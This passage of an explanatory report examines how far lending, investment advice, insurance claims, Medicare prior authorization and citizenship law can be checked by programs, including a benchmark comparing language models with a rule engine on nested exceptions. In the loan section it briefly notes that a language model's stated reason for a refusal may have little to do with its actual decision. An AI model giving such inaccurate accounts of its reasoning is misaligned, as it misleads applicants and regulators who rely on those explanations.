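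Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account that received the unexplained trades, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short, together more than 3,000 times the limit. Anyone watching the monitoring screen had to remember the limit, because the screen did not display it.

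Another control kept prices within 9.5% of the best quote, but it did not apply to these orders, which had arrived before the market opened. It would not have helped much, since an order for unwanted shares at the market price passes a price check. Before the opening, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

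Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### The exact parts of a loan decision

A trading check usually concerns a price, a quantity and a limit, and much of a loan decision is just as exact. For example, if a borrower wants to pay off her credit card, a program can recompute her payment or debt-to-income ratio and compare the result with a threshold.

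The checker needs the date of a loan as well as its size, because some thresholds change every year. US law requires a special appraisal for certain higher-priced mortgages but exempts small loans. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has announced that the exemption threshold will rise from $34,200 to $35,500 for 2027. A $35,000 mortgage is therefore too large for the exemption in December 2026 but small enough in January 2027.

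Required disclosures are a little less exact. Under the CFPB's official commentary on refusal notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender has 30 days to notify the applicant once the application is complete. An application is complete when the lender has everything it "normally considers", so a program can count the 30 days only after someone has settled what that includes.

A refusal must also include a notice of the applicant's rights that is "substantially similar" to the official text. An exact copy meets this requirement, and a program can detect one. If the lender has changed the wording, a strict checker would return "undecided".

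### Reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit. The reasons must be "specific", must be the "principal" ones, and must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023).

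With access to the lender's records, a program can check a good deal of this:

- The letter gives at least one reason, and it does not cite an incomplete application if the lender had enough information to decide.
- Each reason corresponds to a factor that the lender scored or reviewed.
- If the applicant failed the automated score, the reasons come from the score. If she passed it and a loan officer then refused her, they come from what the officer reviewed.
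- If a single fact triggered an automatic refusal, such as a bankruptcy, the letter names it.

The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. The regulation sets no maximum number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

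The letter to the woman with the credit card cited her debt-to-income ratio but didn't mention savings. Under its policy, the lender would still have approved her if her savings had covered six payments, and she was $189.60 short.

The policy is an explicit rule, so a checker can find this omission by changing one condition at a time and applying the rule again. Either a ratio below 40% or enough savings would have led to approval, so both are strong candidates for principal reasons.

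### Two methods, two reasons

Most lenders use a score instead of a two-part rule. The invented score below adds up points for three factors, and an applicant needs 60 to pass. In its commentary, the CFPB accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants.

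| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 26 | 25 | −1 | 38 | 12 |
| Debts relative to income | 14 | 20 | 6 | 22 | 8 |
| Time in current job | 16 | 16 | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| Total | 56 | 61 | 5 | 77 | 21 |

Her debts are the principal reason under the first method, and her payment history is the principal reason under the second. The first method doesn't count her payment history as a reason because it is slightly better than that of people who barely passed. Two lenders with the same score and the same applicant could therefore send different letters and both comply.

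If the second lender gave two reasons, its letter would mention her debts too. But a real model may have dozens of inputs, and the letter has room for only about four reasons. Although the regulation doesn't favor it, the first method seems more useful to someone who wants to apply again, because it compares her with applicants who were only just approved.

Machine learning can widen the disagreement, because both methods assume that each factor earns a definite number of points, and many models do not add up their inputs this way. Suppose a model deducts 10 points only from applicants who have both high debts and a new job, and deducts 7 points from this applicant for a late payment. Correcting either the debts or the job would restore all 10 points, so a method that changes one factor at a time attributes 10 points to the debts, 10 to the job and 7 to the late payment.

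Shapley values, a popular method from game theory, average each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be corrected. Correcting either the debts or the job first restores the 10 points, and correcting the other then adds nothing, so each gets 5. The late payment still gets 7, which makes it the most important reason by this method and the least important by the other, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

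Once a lender has chosen a method, a checker can recompute the reasons and reject any letter that cites different ones. This check shows only that the letter follows the lender's method. Whether the method finds the principal reason depends on what "principal" means.

A language model that decides directly from an application gives no points to compare. It can state a reason, but that reason may have had little to do with the decision, as happened with the models that matched patients to clinical trials. Removing the factor the model cited and running the application again can reveal this here too, but a second refusal isn't conclusive, because another factor might have been enough on its own.

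### What remains of the guidance on AI refusals

The CFPB once had guidance on this problem. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that the duty to give reasons covered decisions made with complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders against picking inaccurate reasons from the official sample form. For example, a lender whose algorithm refuses someone because of their profession should not write "insufficient projected income".

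A simple check of the letter needs a table that links each reason code to a model input. If someone has linked "insufficient projected income" to the profession field, the checker will find a match and wrongly pass the letter.

The Bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. The Bureau's list of *Recent updates* shows no replacement. The regulation remains in force, and the commentary still requires lenders' reasons to match the factors actually scored, but lenders have lost an official explanation of how that duty applies to AI.

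### Discrimination rules in late 2026

Regulation B also prohibits discrimination. For decades it covered disparate impact, under which a neutral policy can be illegal if it harms one group more than others without adequate justification, even if nobody intended this. A CFPB rule published on April 22, 2026 removed that principle. According to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the new commentary prohibits a neutral criterion only if it acts as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to favour or harm people on that basis.

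The change makes part of the law harder to check by machine, because a monitor can measure a gap in approval rates but not the lender's intent. Rerunning the model with only the applicant's name or race changed is still a relevant test, because treating people differently on those grounds remains illegal.

The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026, but faces two lawsuits. Two housing and community groups and two companies that analyse lending data or test credit models for bias, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first in a federal court in Washington. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending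 Protections*, 2026).

The rule also leaves in place disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers loans secured on homes, and under some state laws, as Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out. Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission gave up such claims in August, while 14 state attorneys general reaffirmed their commitment to them. Illinois has enacted a disparate impact standard for credit decisions, according to Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026).

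A checker therefore needs the type of loan, the state and the date to apply the right test. A disparate impact test could apply to an unsecured loan like the woman's under Illinois law but not under the federal credit rule. Where a test of group differences applies, the lender still has to choose among fairness criteria that can conflict.

On April 17, 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses or bad decisions from faulty or misused models. They also rescinded 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance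 with Risk-Based Approach*. At a large bank, it therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a language model that drafts refusal letters, although Regulation B still applies to those letters.

### Advice in the client's best interest

A lender has to tell an applicant why it refused her, but it doesn't have to show that refusal was best for her. US brokers have a more demanding duty when they recommend investments to retail customers. Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, requires them to act in the customer's best interest and not put their own interest first. An older FINRA rule, which still covers some other clients, requires recommendations to be suitable.

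Suppose a retired woman has $300,000 in savings and needs $40,000 for a new roof in three years. An AI adviser recommends that she put $280,000 into an annuity, which pays a regular income but charges her for large withdrawals in the first seven years. A checker can reject this, because only $20,000 would remain freely available:

savings(x) − amount(y) ≥ plannedSpending(x)

The adviser then recommends an annuity of $150,000, which passes. A program could also check that the file records her age, goals and risk tolerance, and that she received the required disclosures in time.

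Costs can be partly checked. Funds often sell the same portfolio in several share classes with different fees. If one class charges 5% at the start and another charges an extra 1% a year, the second is cheaper for a client who sells after two years, but the first is cheaper for one who stays for ten. The comparison is arithmetic, but it depends on the client's guess about how long she will hold the fund.

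Some breaches of the duty show up only across many trades. An adviser who trades too often can earn commissions while the client loses money, even if each trade looks reasonable. Suppose an account averages $100,000 over a year and pays $22,000 in costs. It must gain 22% to break even. As a rule of thumb, regulators treat costs above 20% as a sign of excessive trading, so a program can easily flag this account.

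None of these checks shows that the $150,000 annuity is in the woman's best interest. She might do better with a low-cost bond fund, or she might value a guaranteed income enough to justify the annuity's fees. The answer depends on how much she fears outliving her savings and whether she wants to leave money to her children. Regulation Best Interest requires the broker to weigh costs and reasonably available alternatives, though not to find the single best product. A program can check that the file lists three alternatives, but it can't tell from the list whether anyone seriously considered them.

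### Reporting rules as shared code

Agreeing on one coded reading is easier for the rules on reporting trades. Banks must report their derivatives trades to regulators, and the EU's current format has 203 fields. If each bank interprets the fields for itself when a trade is unusual, the two parties may report the same trade differently.

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body, tackles this with its Digital Regulatory Reporting project. Experts from member firms agree on how to interpret each field in the rules and publish that interpretation as code that people can read and computers can run. The code takes its data from a standard description of trades called the Common Domain Model. A bank can use the code to produce its reports, or run it alongside its own system and investigate any differences. The project began with US rules that took effect in December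 2022 and has since added the EU, the UK, Japan and other jurisdictions.

ARc, the Amazon service that financial firms can also buy, instead formalises one company's policy at a time. With a shared version, many specialists examine the same translation, and a correction helps every firm that uses it. If the specialists all misread a rule, however, every firm that relies on the code will make the same mistake, and comparing the firms' reports won't reveal it. ISDA's reading also doesn't bind regulators, so each bank remains responsible for what it reports.

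The project probably works as well as it does because the inputs are already structured and the firms have little reason to disagree about, for example, how to read a date field. Firms might disagree more about the definition of "suitable", since a broker that earns a commission on annuities could gain a lot from a generous one.

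## What can be checked in an insurance decision?

An insurance contract sets out the rules for deciding claims before any arise. It describes the losses the insurer covers, excludes some of them, and often restores some coverage through exceptions to the exclusions. This regular structure makes insurance contracts attractive to people who want to turn legal texts into programs. *Equitable Access to Justice* (2024) describes the ideal as a contract that regulators can audit and customers can query with a simple command.

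### An exception to an exception

Suppose a home insurance policy covers sudden damage, except damage by water, unless the water came from a burst pipe, unless the home had been empty for more than 30 days. For a claim x, the exclusion is

excluded(x) ↔ water(x) ∧ ¬(burstPipe(x) ∧ daysEmpty(x) ≤ 30)

Two families each come home to find that a burst pipe has brought down the kitchen ceiling. One had been away for 12 days and the other for 45.

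| | Away for 12 days | Away for 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Water caused the damage | True | True |
| The water came from a burst pipe | True | True |
| The home was empty for 30 days or less | True | False |
| The exception for burst pipes applies | True | False |
| The policy excludes the claim | False | True |

The insurer pays the first family and refuses the second.

The English sentence has another possible reading, in which a long absence is a second exception to the exclusion:

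excluded(x) ↔ water(x) ∧ ¬burstPipe(x) ∧ daysEmpty(x) ≤ 30

Under this formula the insurer pays both families. It would also pay for any water damage in a home that had stood empty for months, which no insurer would intend. A human reader rejects this reading without thinking about it. But if a language model translated the clause this way, a test with the 12-day claim wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the insurer pays that claim under both formulas.

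The program also needs a definition of "empty". If a neighbour slept in the house for one weekend, the count of days might start again. Contracts often define such words, sometimes in unexpected ways. *ATA* (2025), which translates insurance terms into logic, gives the example of a contract whose definition of "relative" excludes cousins. If the translation used the ordinary meaning, the program would approve claims the contract doesn't cover.

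Some clauses leave the decision to a person. *Computable Contracts in the Financial Services Industry* (2022) discusses a clause that lists the conditions under which a financial institution may cancel a contract. A program can test the conditions, but someone at the institution still has to decide whether to cancel.

Language models have had mixed success translating insurance contracts into programs. In *Equitable Access to Justice*, GPT-4o produced a muddled and partly incorrect program from a simplified health insurance contract, and the newer o1-preview did much better. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) had each model it tested encode three kinds of health cover five times in Prolog, a logic programming language, and then ran test claims through the resulting programs. Two of the three kinds of cover came from a student health plan that experts at Stanford had already encoded by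 hand. An insurer could avoid the translation by drafting the contract in a restricted form of English that a computer can read. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (2026) cites InsurLE, one such language for insurance.

### Language models and nested exceptions

If models can read contracts, an insurer might skip the encoding and ask a model whether a claim qualifies. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested this on 225 cases. All three work for Aethis, which develops a competing product that applies encoded rules with a solver.

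| Domain | Source of the rules | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of life in the UK, for citizenship | UK law and official guidance | 56 |
| English language, for citizenship | Official guidance | 43 |
| Certification of spacecraft crew | An invented statute | 68 |
| Construction insurance | Invented wording, modelled on clauses from the London market | 58 |

The first domain draws on the British Nationality Act, which researchers first encoded as a logic program in 1986. The construction policy has the longest chain of exceptions:

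- The insurer never pays to repair the defective part itself.
- It pays for damage that the failure causes to other property.
- It doesn't pay for access damage, which is damage done to reach the defect.
- It does pay for access damage if the project is worth at least £100 million.
- It doesn't if the defect was in the design.
- It does after all if the project is worth at least £500 million.

If a claim for access damage meets the policy's other conditions, the last four lines reduce to

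covered(x) ↔ value(x) ≥ 100 ∧ (¬designDefect(x) ∨ value(x) ≥ 500)

with the value in millions of pounds and ∨ for "or". A £200 million project with a design defect gets nothing for access damage, while a £500 million project with the same defect gets paid.

The language models received the full text of the rules and the facts of each case, and answered yes or no. The engine received the same facts, along with rules that people had encoded in advance. Every leading model tested on the two citizenship domains answered all the cases correctly. The researchers tested the other two domains, which were harder, in March 2026 and again in April, when they added 16 insurance cases.

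| | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | Insurance, March | Insurance, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 | Not tested | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 | Not tested | 72 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 68 of 68 | Not tested | 74 of 74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68 of 68 | Not retested | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Not tested | Not tested | 46 of 58 | 65 of 74 |
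| Aethis engine | 68 of 68 | 68 of 68 | 58 of 58 | 74 of 74 |

In March, all the errors were wrong refusals. The spacecraft statute requires 500 flight hours and a licence. It exempts people aged 60 or over, except on orbital missions, and it always exempts anyone with 1,000 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 refused a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence on every run, as if the 1,000-hour exemption also depended on age. It failed seven spacecraft cases, and when the researchers ran each one ten times, all 70 answers were wrong, so taking a majority vote would not have helped.

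The researchers then tried to fix the problem by telling the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warning it about chains of exceptions. Wrong refusals on the spacecraft cases fell from seven to four, but the model now approved 20 applicants who did not qualify, including some with 499 flight hours. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. GPT-5.4 made only one error with the same instructions. The researchers tried only one set of new instructions, so a different prompt might work better. Simpson and colleagues have announced a test of three other prompts but have not yet run it.

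### A model that changes under the same name

GPT-5.4 scored 96.6% on the construction cases in March and 100% in April, with the same prompt and no announced version change. In March it refused a claim for access damage on a £500 million project with a design defect but accepted the same claim at £800 million. In April it accepted both. Simpson and colleagues consider this the central problem, because a regulator who approved the system based on its March score would have approved a system whose behaviour had changed by April.

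The GPT-5.4 result is weak evidence on its own because it involves only two of 58 cases and the model's answers can vary by chance. Claude Opus 4.6 is a better example, since it consistently failed the same seven cases in March and failed only one of the 68 in April. An undetected difference in the test software could still be responsible. The researchers had earlier reported a score of 27% for GPT-5.3 on 11 insurance cases, then corrected it to 64% after finding that their software had cut off some of its answers. They also withdrew a finding about GPT-5.4 because they could not reproduce it. They could not repeat the GPT-5.3 test because OpenAI had withdrawn the model.

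Since the best models had caught up on the original insurance cases, the researchers wrote 20 harder ones. The engine got all 20 right, and so did GPT-5.4 when they set it to reason briefly before answering. At its default setting, GPT-5.4 got 19, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 got 18. With so few cases, these differences could easily be due to chance.

The three configurations that made mistakes all failed the same case, in which a £200 million project had access damage that was not caused by the defective part failing. The models' answer was that the insurer should pay, because the project was large enough for the policy to restore cover for access damage. The engine's answer was that the insurer should not pay, because the damage never fell within the basic cover for other property. The commentary in the policy text supports the engine's answer. But people usually cause access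 damage deliberately, to reach the defect, so a lawyer might ask what the restored cover was for if it excluded such damage. The lead author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the construction cases, and no construction insurance professional has validated them.

### How much the comparison shows

The engine's perfect scores were guaranteed because the researchers defined the correct answer to each of the 225 cases as the one that follows from the encoded rules, which is what the engine computes. If they had encoded a clause wrongly, the engine would still have scored 100%, and a model that read the clause correctly would have been marked wrong.

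LegalBench, a public collection of legal questions, offers a fairer test because other people wrote the questions and answers. The researchers used 949 cases from nine of its tasks. They chose three tasks that suited the engine, such as deciding whether evidence is hearsay, and drew the other six at random. This time the facts came as ordinary text, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted them and the engine applied the rules. The three models in the table answered the same questions directly.

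| Tasks | Cases | Sonnet 4.6 with the engine | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three chosen for their fit | 99 | 96 | 75 | 88 | 89 |
| Six drawn at random | 850 | 804 | 796 | 791 | 506 |
| All nine | 949 | 900 | 871 | 879 | 595 |

The engine's lead over all three models is statistically significant on the nine tasks together. On the six random tasks, it is significant only against GPT-5.4, whose low score is mostly due to the prompt's format. On one of these tasks, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to almost everything when the prompt included worked examples, and its accuracy rose from 54% to 93% without them.

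On the three chosen tasks, the lead is 21 percentage points over Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8 over Claude Opus 4.7, compared with between 1 and 2 points on the six random tasks. The chosen tasks were also evaluated less strictly, because the researchers had refined the engine's instructions using all of those tasks' test cases, including the half they later set aside for the final score. They disclose this and recommend caution about the smaller tasks. An engine probably helps when a rule has several parts to combine, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

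The paper is clear about what the engine can guarantee. It divides the work into three levels:

| Level | Task | Example of an error | Does the engine prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the source text | The system misses an amendment to the policy | No |
| 2 | Turn the text into rules | An exception attaches to the wrong exclusion | No |
| 3 | Apply the rules to a case | The insurer refuses a claim that an exception covers | Yes |

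The uncertainty moves from each individual decision to the writing of the rules, where people can examine it once. Aethis checks the second level with test cases that experts write, but nobody has independently reviewed the generated rules against authoritative legal interpretations. The paper leaves open whether a change in the model that writes the rules could produce wrong rules that still pass those tests.

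These levels leave out the facts of the case. In the construction tests, one field stated whether the defect was in the design, the materials or the workmanship, but in a real claim the insurer and the builder may each hire engineers to argue about this.

Aethis has a commercial interest in these results, and language models have improved since the first tests, with the best now matching the engine on most of its own cases. The case for a fixed, versioned set of rules still holds, because it doesn't depend on the models being less accurate. If a builder disputes a refusal two years later, the insurer can retrieve the rules it used that day, run the claim again and show which clause decided it. If a supplier can update a model at any time, two identical claims a month apart may get different answers, even when the update is an improvement. An insurer could avoid silent changes by running a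 fixed copy of an open model on its own computers, but it would still have no rule to inspect. The main drawback of a fixed rule set is that an error in it affects every matching claim until someone notices.

### Documentary criteria and medical necessity

Health insurers often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get approval before the insurer will pay for a treatment. Some of the criteria concern what is in the patient's file. Suppose an insurer pays for steroid injections into the spine if the file contains a scan from the past year and a record of six weeks of physiotherapy, and if the patient has had fewer than four injections in the past 12 months. A program can check all three criteria from dates and counts, provided the file is complete.

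The insurer may also require that the treatment be medically necessary. The documentary criteria are meant to indicate this, but they can be wrong. A patient who needs the injection may fail a criterion because she stopped physiotherapy after two weeks, when it made the pain unbearable. Another patient may meet all three criteria even though his pain comes from his hip.

Documents also take effort to produce. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes a cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours to his clinic for such injections. The clinic asked him to make an extra trip to fill in a form about how he felt, and he didn't go. If that form is missing from his file, a checker can detect that, but it can't determine anything about his back from the missing form.

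### Laws against denial by AI alone

California's SB 1120 took effect on January 1, 2025, according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*. The law forbids an AI tool to "deny, delay, or modify" care based even partly on medical necessity (*California SB 1120*, 2024, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may make such a decision, after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

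Of the three results a checker can return, the law forbids "reject" when the question is medical necessity. The checker may still return "undecided" and pass the file to a physician. The ban does not cover refusals on other grounds, such as a policy that lapsed before the treatment. A refusal over a missing physiotherapy record rests at least partly on medical necessity if the record is meant to show that the injection is necessary, even if the insurer presents the ground as purely administrative.

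The law doesn't expressly permit automatic approval either. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for licensed professionals, and a strict reader could apply it to approvals. However, another part of the law allows a health plan's ordinary staff to approve requests and requires a licence only to deny or modify them.

SB 1120 also imposes duties that vary widely in how easily a program can check them.

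| Duty | What a program can check | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Decide within five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases | The dates | Whether the case was urgent |
| Explain a denial and name the professional responsible, with a direct phone number | Whether each item is in the letter | Whether the explanation is clear |
| Don't rely solely on data about groups of patients | Whether the tool's answer changes when the patient's own record changes | Whether it gives that record enough weight |
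| Don't discriminate against patients | Differences between groups or between matched patients | Whether a difference is unlawful |
| Don't cause harm, directly or indirectly | Nothing before the decision takes effect | Almost everything |

### Medicare's experiment

Medicare, the US public insurer for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, is testing a similar division of labour. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, announced a six-year programme called WISeR in *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). It began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, one technology company handles the prior authorization requests, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. WISeR covers 13 kinds of service that the government considers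 prone to fraud or misuse, including spinal injections and knee surgery for arthritis.

The companies apply Medicare's existing coverage criteria. CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every "non-affirmation" (a refusal to approve a request in advance) and lets doctors resubmit as often as they like. But the companies earn a share of the spending they avert, as CMS's *WISeR Provider Fact Sheet* explains, so a refusal that stands can earn them money. CMS adjusts the payments for accuracy and speed. It also audits the companies' decisions and can penalise inaccurate ones, the National Law Review reports.

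Cohere Health, the company in Texas, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the programme, quotes this and adds that officials estimated that only 62% of Texas requests were approved at the first attempt. Both statements could be true, because software that only approves requests can still leave more than a third of them waiting for a clinician or another document.

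The rollout has gone badly in several respects. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, presents about 1,000 pages of government records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing. She says they show widespread delays and denials and include reports of harm to patients. Within three months, CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct problems, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. Fu (2026) reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found in May that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it. Senate Democrats tried to end the programme in July but lost a party-line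 vote, according to Olsen (2026) in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

A research letter in the medical journal *JAMA* compared the six states with the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, use of spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and use of the other services fell by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Whether the programme works depends on this, and checking each decision against the coverage criteria cannot settle it.

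### Why approval is easier to automate than denial

One reason is logical. If an insurer has promised to pay for any request that meets certain criteria, a program can justify an approval by checking that the request meets them. But a patient who fails a criterion may still need the treatment, as the patient who gave up physiotherapy shows. To justify a denial, someone has to rule out every other reason the treatment might be necessary, and no list of those reasons is complete.

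A wrong denial leaves a sick person untreated, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, although an unnecessary operation can hurt the patient too. Insurers also save money by refusing, which already gives them a motive to limit approvals, so there is more reason to supervise refusals by law.

This asymmetry doesn't hold for every medical decision. In Utah's prescription pilot, the dangerous mistake is renewing a drug that harms the patient, so physicians review the AI's approvals before the pharmacy receives them. Legislators have to decide which error is worse in each setting before choosing which results a program may return without human review.

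A ban on automatic denial also protects patients only if a clinician actually reviews the case. Critics of WISeR told TechTarget that busy clinicians often defer to the software. A clinician who receives a file knows that the program didn't approve it, and may take that as a reason to refuse. A computer can record that she had the file open for 40 seconds and signed the refusal. So short a review would be suspicious, but a longer one wouldn't prove that she had thought about the patient.

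The ban also doesn't limit how strict the automatic criteria are. An insurer could set them so that the program approves only one request in 20 and sends the rest to a slow queue. Regulators would therefore need to know what share of requests the program approves and how long the others wait, as well as who signed the denials.

### Colorado's tests for unfair discrimination

Insurers also use models to decide whom to insure and what to charge. The Colorado Revised Statutes section *Insurers’ use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021) prohibits insurers from discriminating unfairly through algorithms and outside data such as credit scores. The protected characteristics include race, religion, sex and disability, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023).

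The rules that implement it are narrower. Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers that use such data to have procedures for finding out whether it leads to unfair discrimination by race. They must correct any discrimination detected by the state's quantitative tests, but the state has not yet adopted those tests. An amended bulletin, summarised in ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, excuses insurers from describing such testing in their annual reports until the tests are adopted.

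| Line of insurance | Must have procedures? | Official test | Threshold in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Yes | Draft published in 2023, not adopted | None |
| Private cars | Yes | Not adopted | None |
| Health benefit plans | Yes | Not adopted | None |

The 2023 draft from the Colorado Division of Insurance covered only life insurers. It would have had them estimate customers' race with a statistical method that uses first names, surnames and addresses. The American Academy of Actuaries commented on another draft, which defines "motor vehicle" and uses the same method. That draft still lacked a threshold, and the actuaries warned against relying on p-values. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the measured one if the two groups really had the same rate. These invented figures show the difficulty:

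| People in each group | Approval rates | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% and 80% | 10 points | About 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 90% and 89% | 1 point | About 0.47 |
| 100,000 | 90% and 89% | 1 point | Far below 0.001 |

With the usual cut-off of 0.05, a small insurer with a ten-point gap would pass and a very large one with a one-point gap would fail. The state therefore also needs to decide how large a gap matters, because statistical methods can't determine that.

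Errors in the estimates of race can also hide part of a gap in approval rates. Suppose the insurer approves 90% of one group and 80% of the other, and a fifth of the people in each estimated group actually belong to the other group. If those people are approved at the same rate as the rest of their true group, the measured rates will be 88% and 82%. The measured gap will be six points instead of ten, so the insurer would pass a test with a threshold of seven.

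## What can be checked in a government decision?

A benefit office has to apply the statute as the legislature passed it, including the parts that the drafters left vague or put in a schedule. It can't reword a clause that is hard to code, as an insurer can in next year's policy. Researchers have been turning statutes into programs since the 1970s, and the best-known attempt covered British citizenship law.

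### The British Nationality Act as a program

In the summer of 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, spent two months translating most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic without any expert legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe the result. Section 1(1) gives citizenship to a person born in the UK after the Act took effect if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or is settled in the UK. As a rule, this becomes

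bornInUK(x) ∧ birthDate(x) = d ∧ d ≥ 1 January 1983 ∧ qualifyingParent(x, d) → becomesCitizen(x, d, section 1(1))

Two more rules define a qualifying parent, one for citizens and one for settled people. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards from the conclusion, asks the user for the facts it needs, and can list the rules it applied.

The team's first version concluded only that x was a citizen. But section 1(3) lets some children register if they are not already citizens under the first two subsections, so the rule also had to record the date and the section. The team then found that section 47 lets a child become legitimate when its parents marry. A man could therefore legally become a child's father on a particular date, so the team had to change every rule that mentioned a parent.

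The rule on abandoned babies caused a subtler problem. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The team used Prolog, which treats anything it cannot prove as false. If the parents are unknown, a program that translates the section directly cannot prove that either qualifies, so it concludes that neither does. It then takes the contrary as shown and refuses citizenship to the babies the section protects. The team solved this by treating the contrary as shown only when both parents are known and neither qualifies. This exposed a gap in the Act, which has no provision for a child whose foreign parents turn up later.

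Some conditions need a person's judgment. The Act uses terms such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English" without defining them. The program treats such a condition as met and attaches it to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." Section 3(4) lets the Secretary of State extend a 12-month limit to six years in special circumstances. The team wrote one rule for the ordinary limit and another that applies only if the Secretary of State has decided to extend it. The program can use that decision but contains nothing to help the Secretary of State reach it.

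The translation covered about 50 of the Act's 73 pages. The rest was mostly amendments to other laws, repeals, offences and further decisions at the Secretary of State's discretion. Sergot and colleagues found less ambiguity than they expected, but acknowledged that no rigorous method can show that a set of rules is the right translation. Simpson and colleagues are now testing a rule-based system for citizenship, the immigration counterpart of their insurance engine, in a UK pilot. The system prepares assessments, and solicitors make the decisions.

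### General rules and exceptions in Catala

Statutes usually state a general rule first and its exceptions later. This pattern produced contradictory rules when ARc translated Ryanair's refund policy. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language that avoids such contradictions by letting an exception override the general rule.

Their main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts up to $250,000 of the profit from selling a home, or $500,000 for some couples who file jointly. Slightly simplified, the limit looks like this:

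```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000
exception definition gain_cap
  under condition paragraph_A_applies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

A lawyer and a programmer write the code together, placing each piece directly below the paragraph of law it implements. If two definitions apply and neither is an exception to the other, the program stops with an error. One sentence of the statute can raise several questions. For example, the exemption requires the seller to have owned the home and lived in it for two of the past five years. The code has to specify how many days that is (730, under the tax regulations) and whether the periods of ownership and residence must overlap (they need not).

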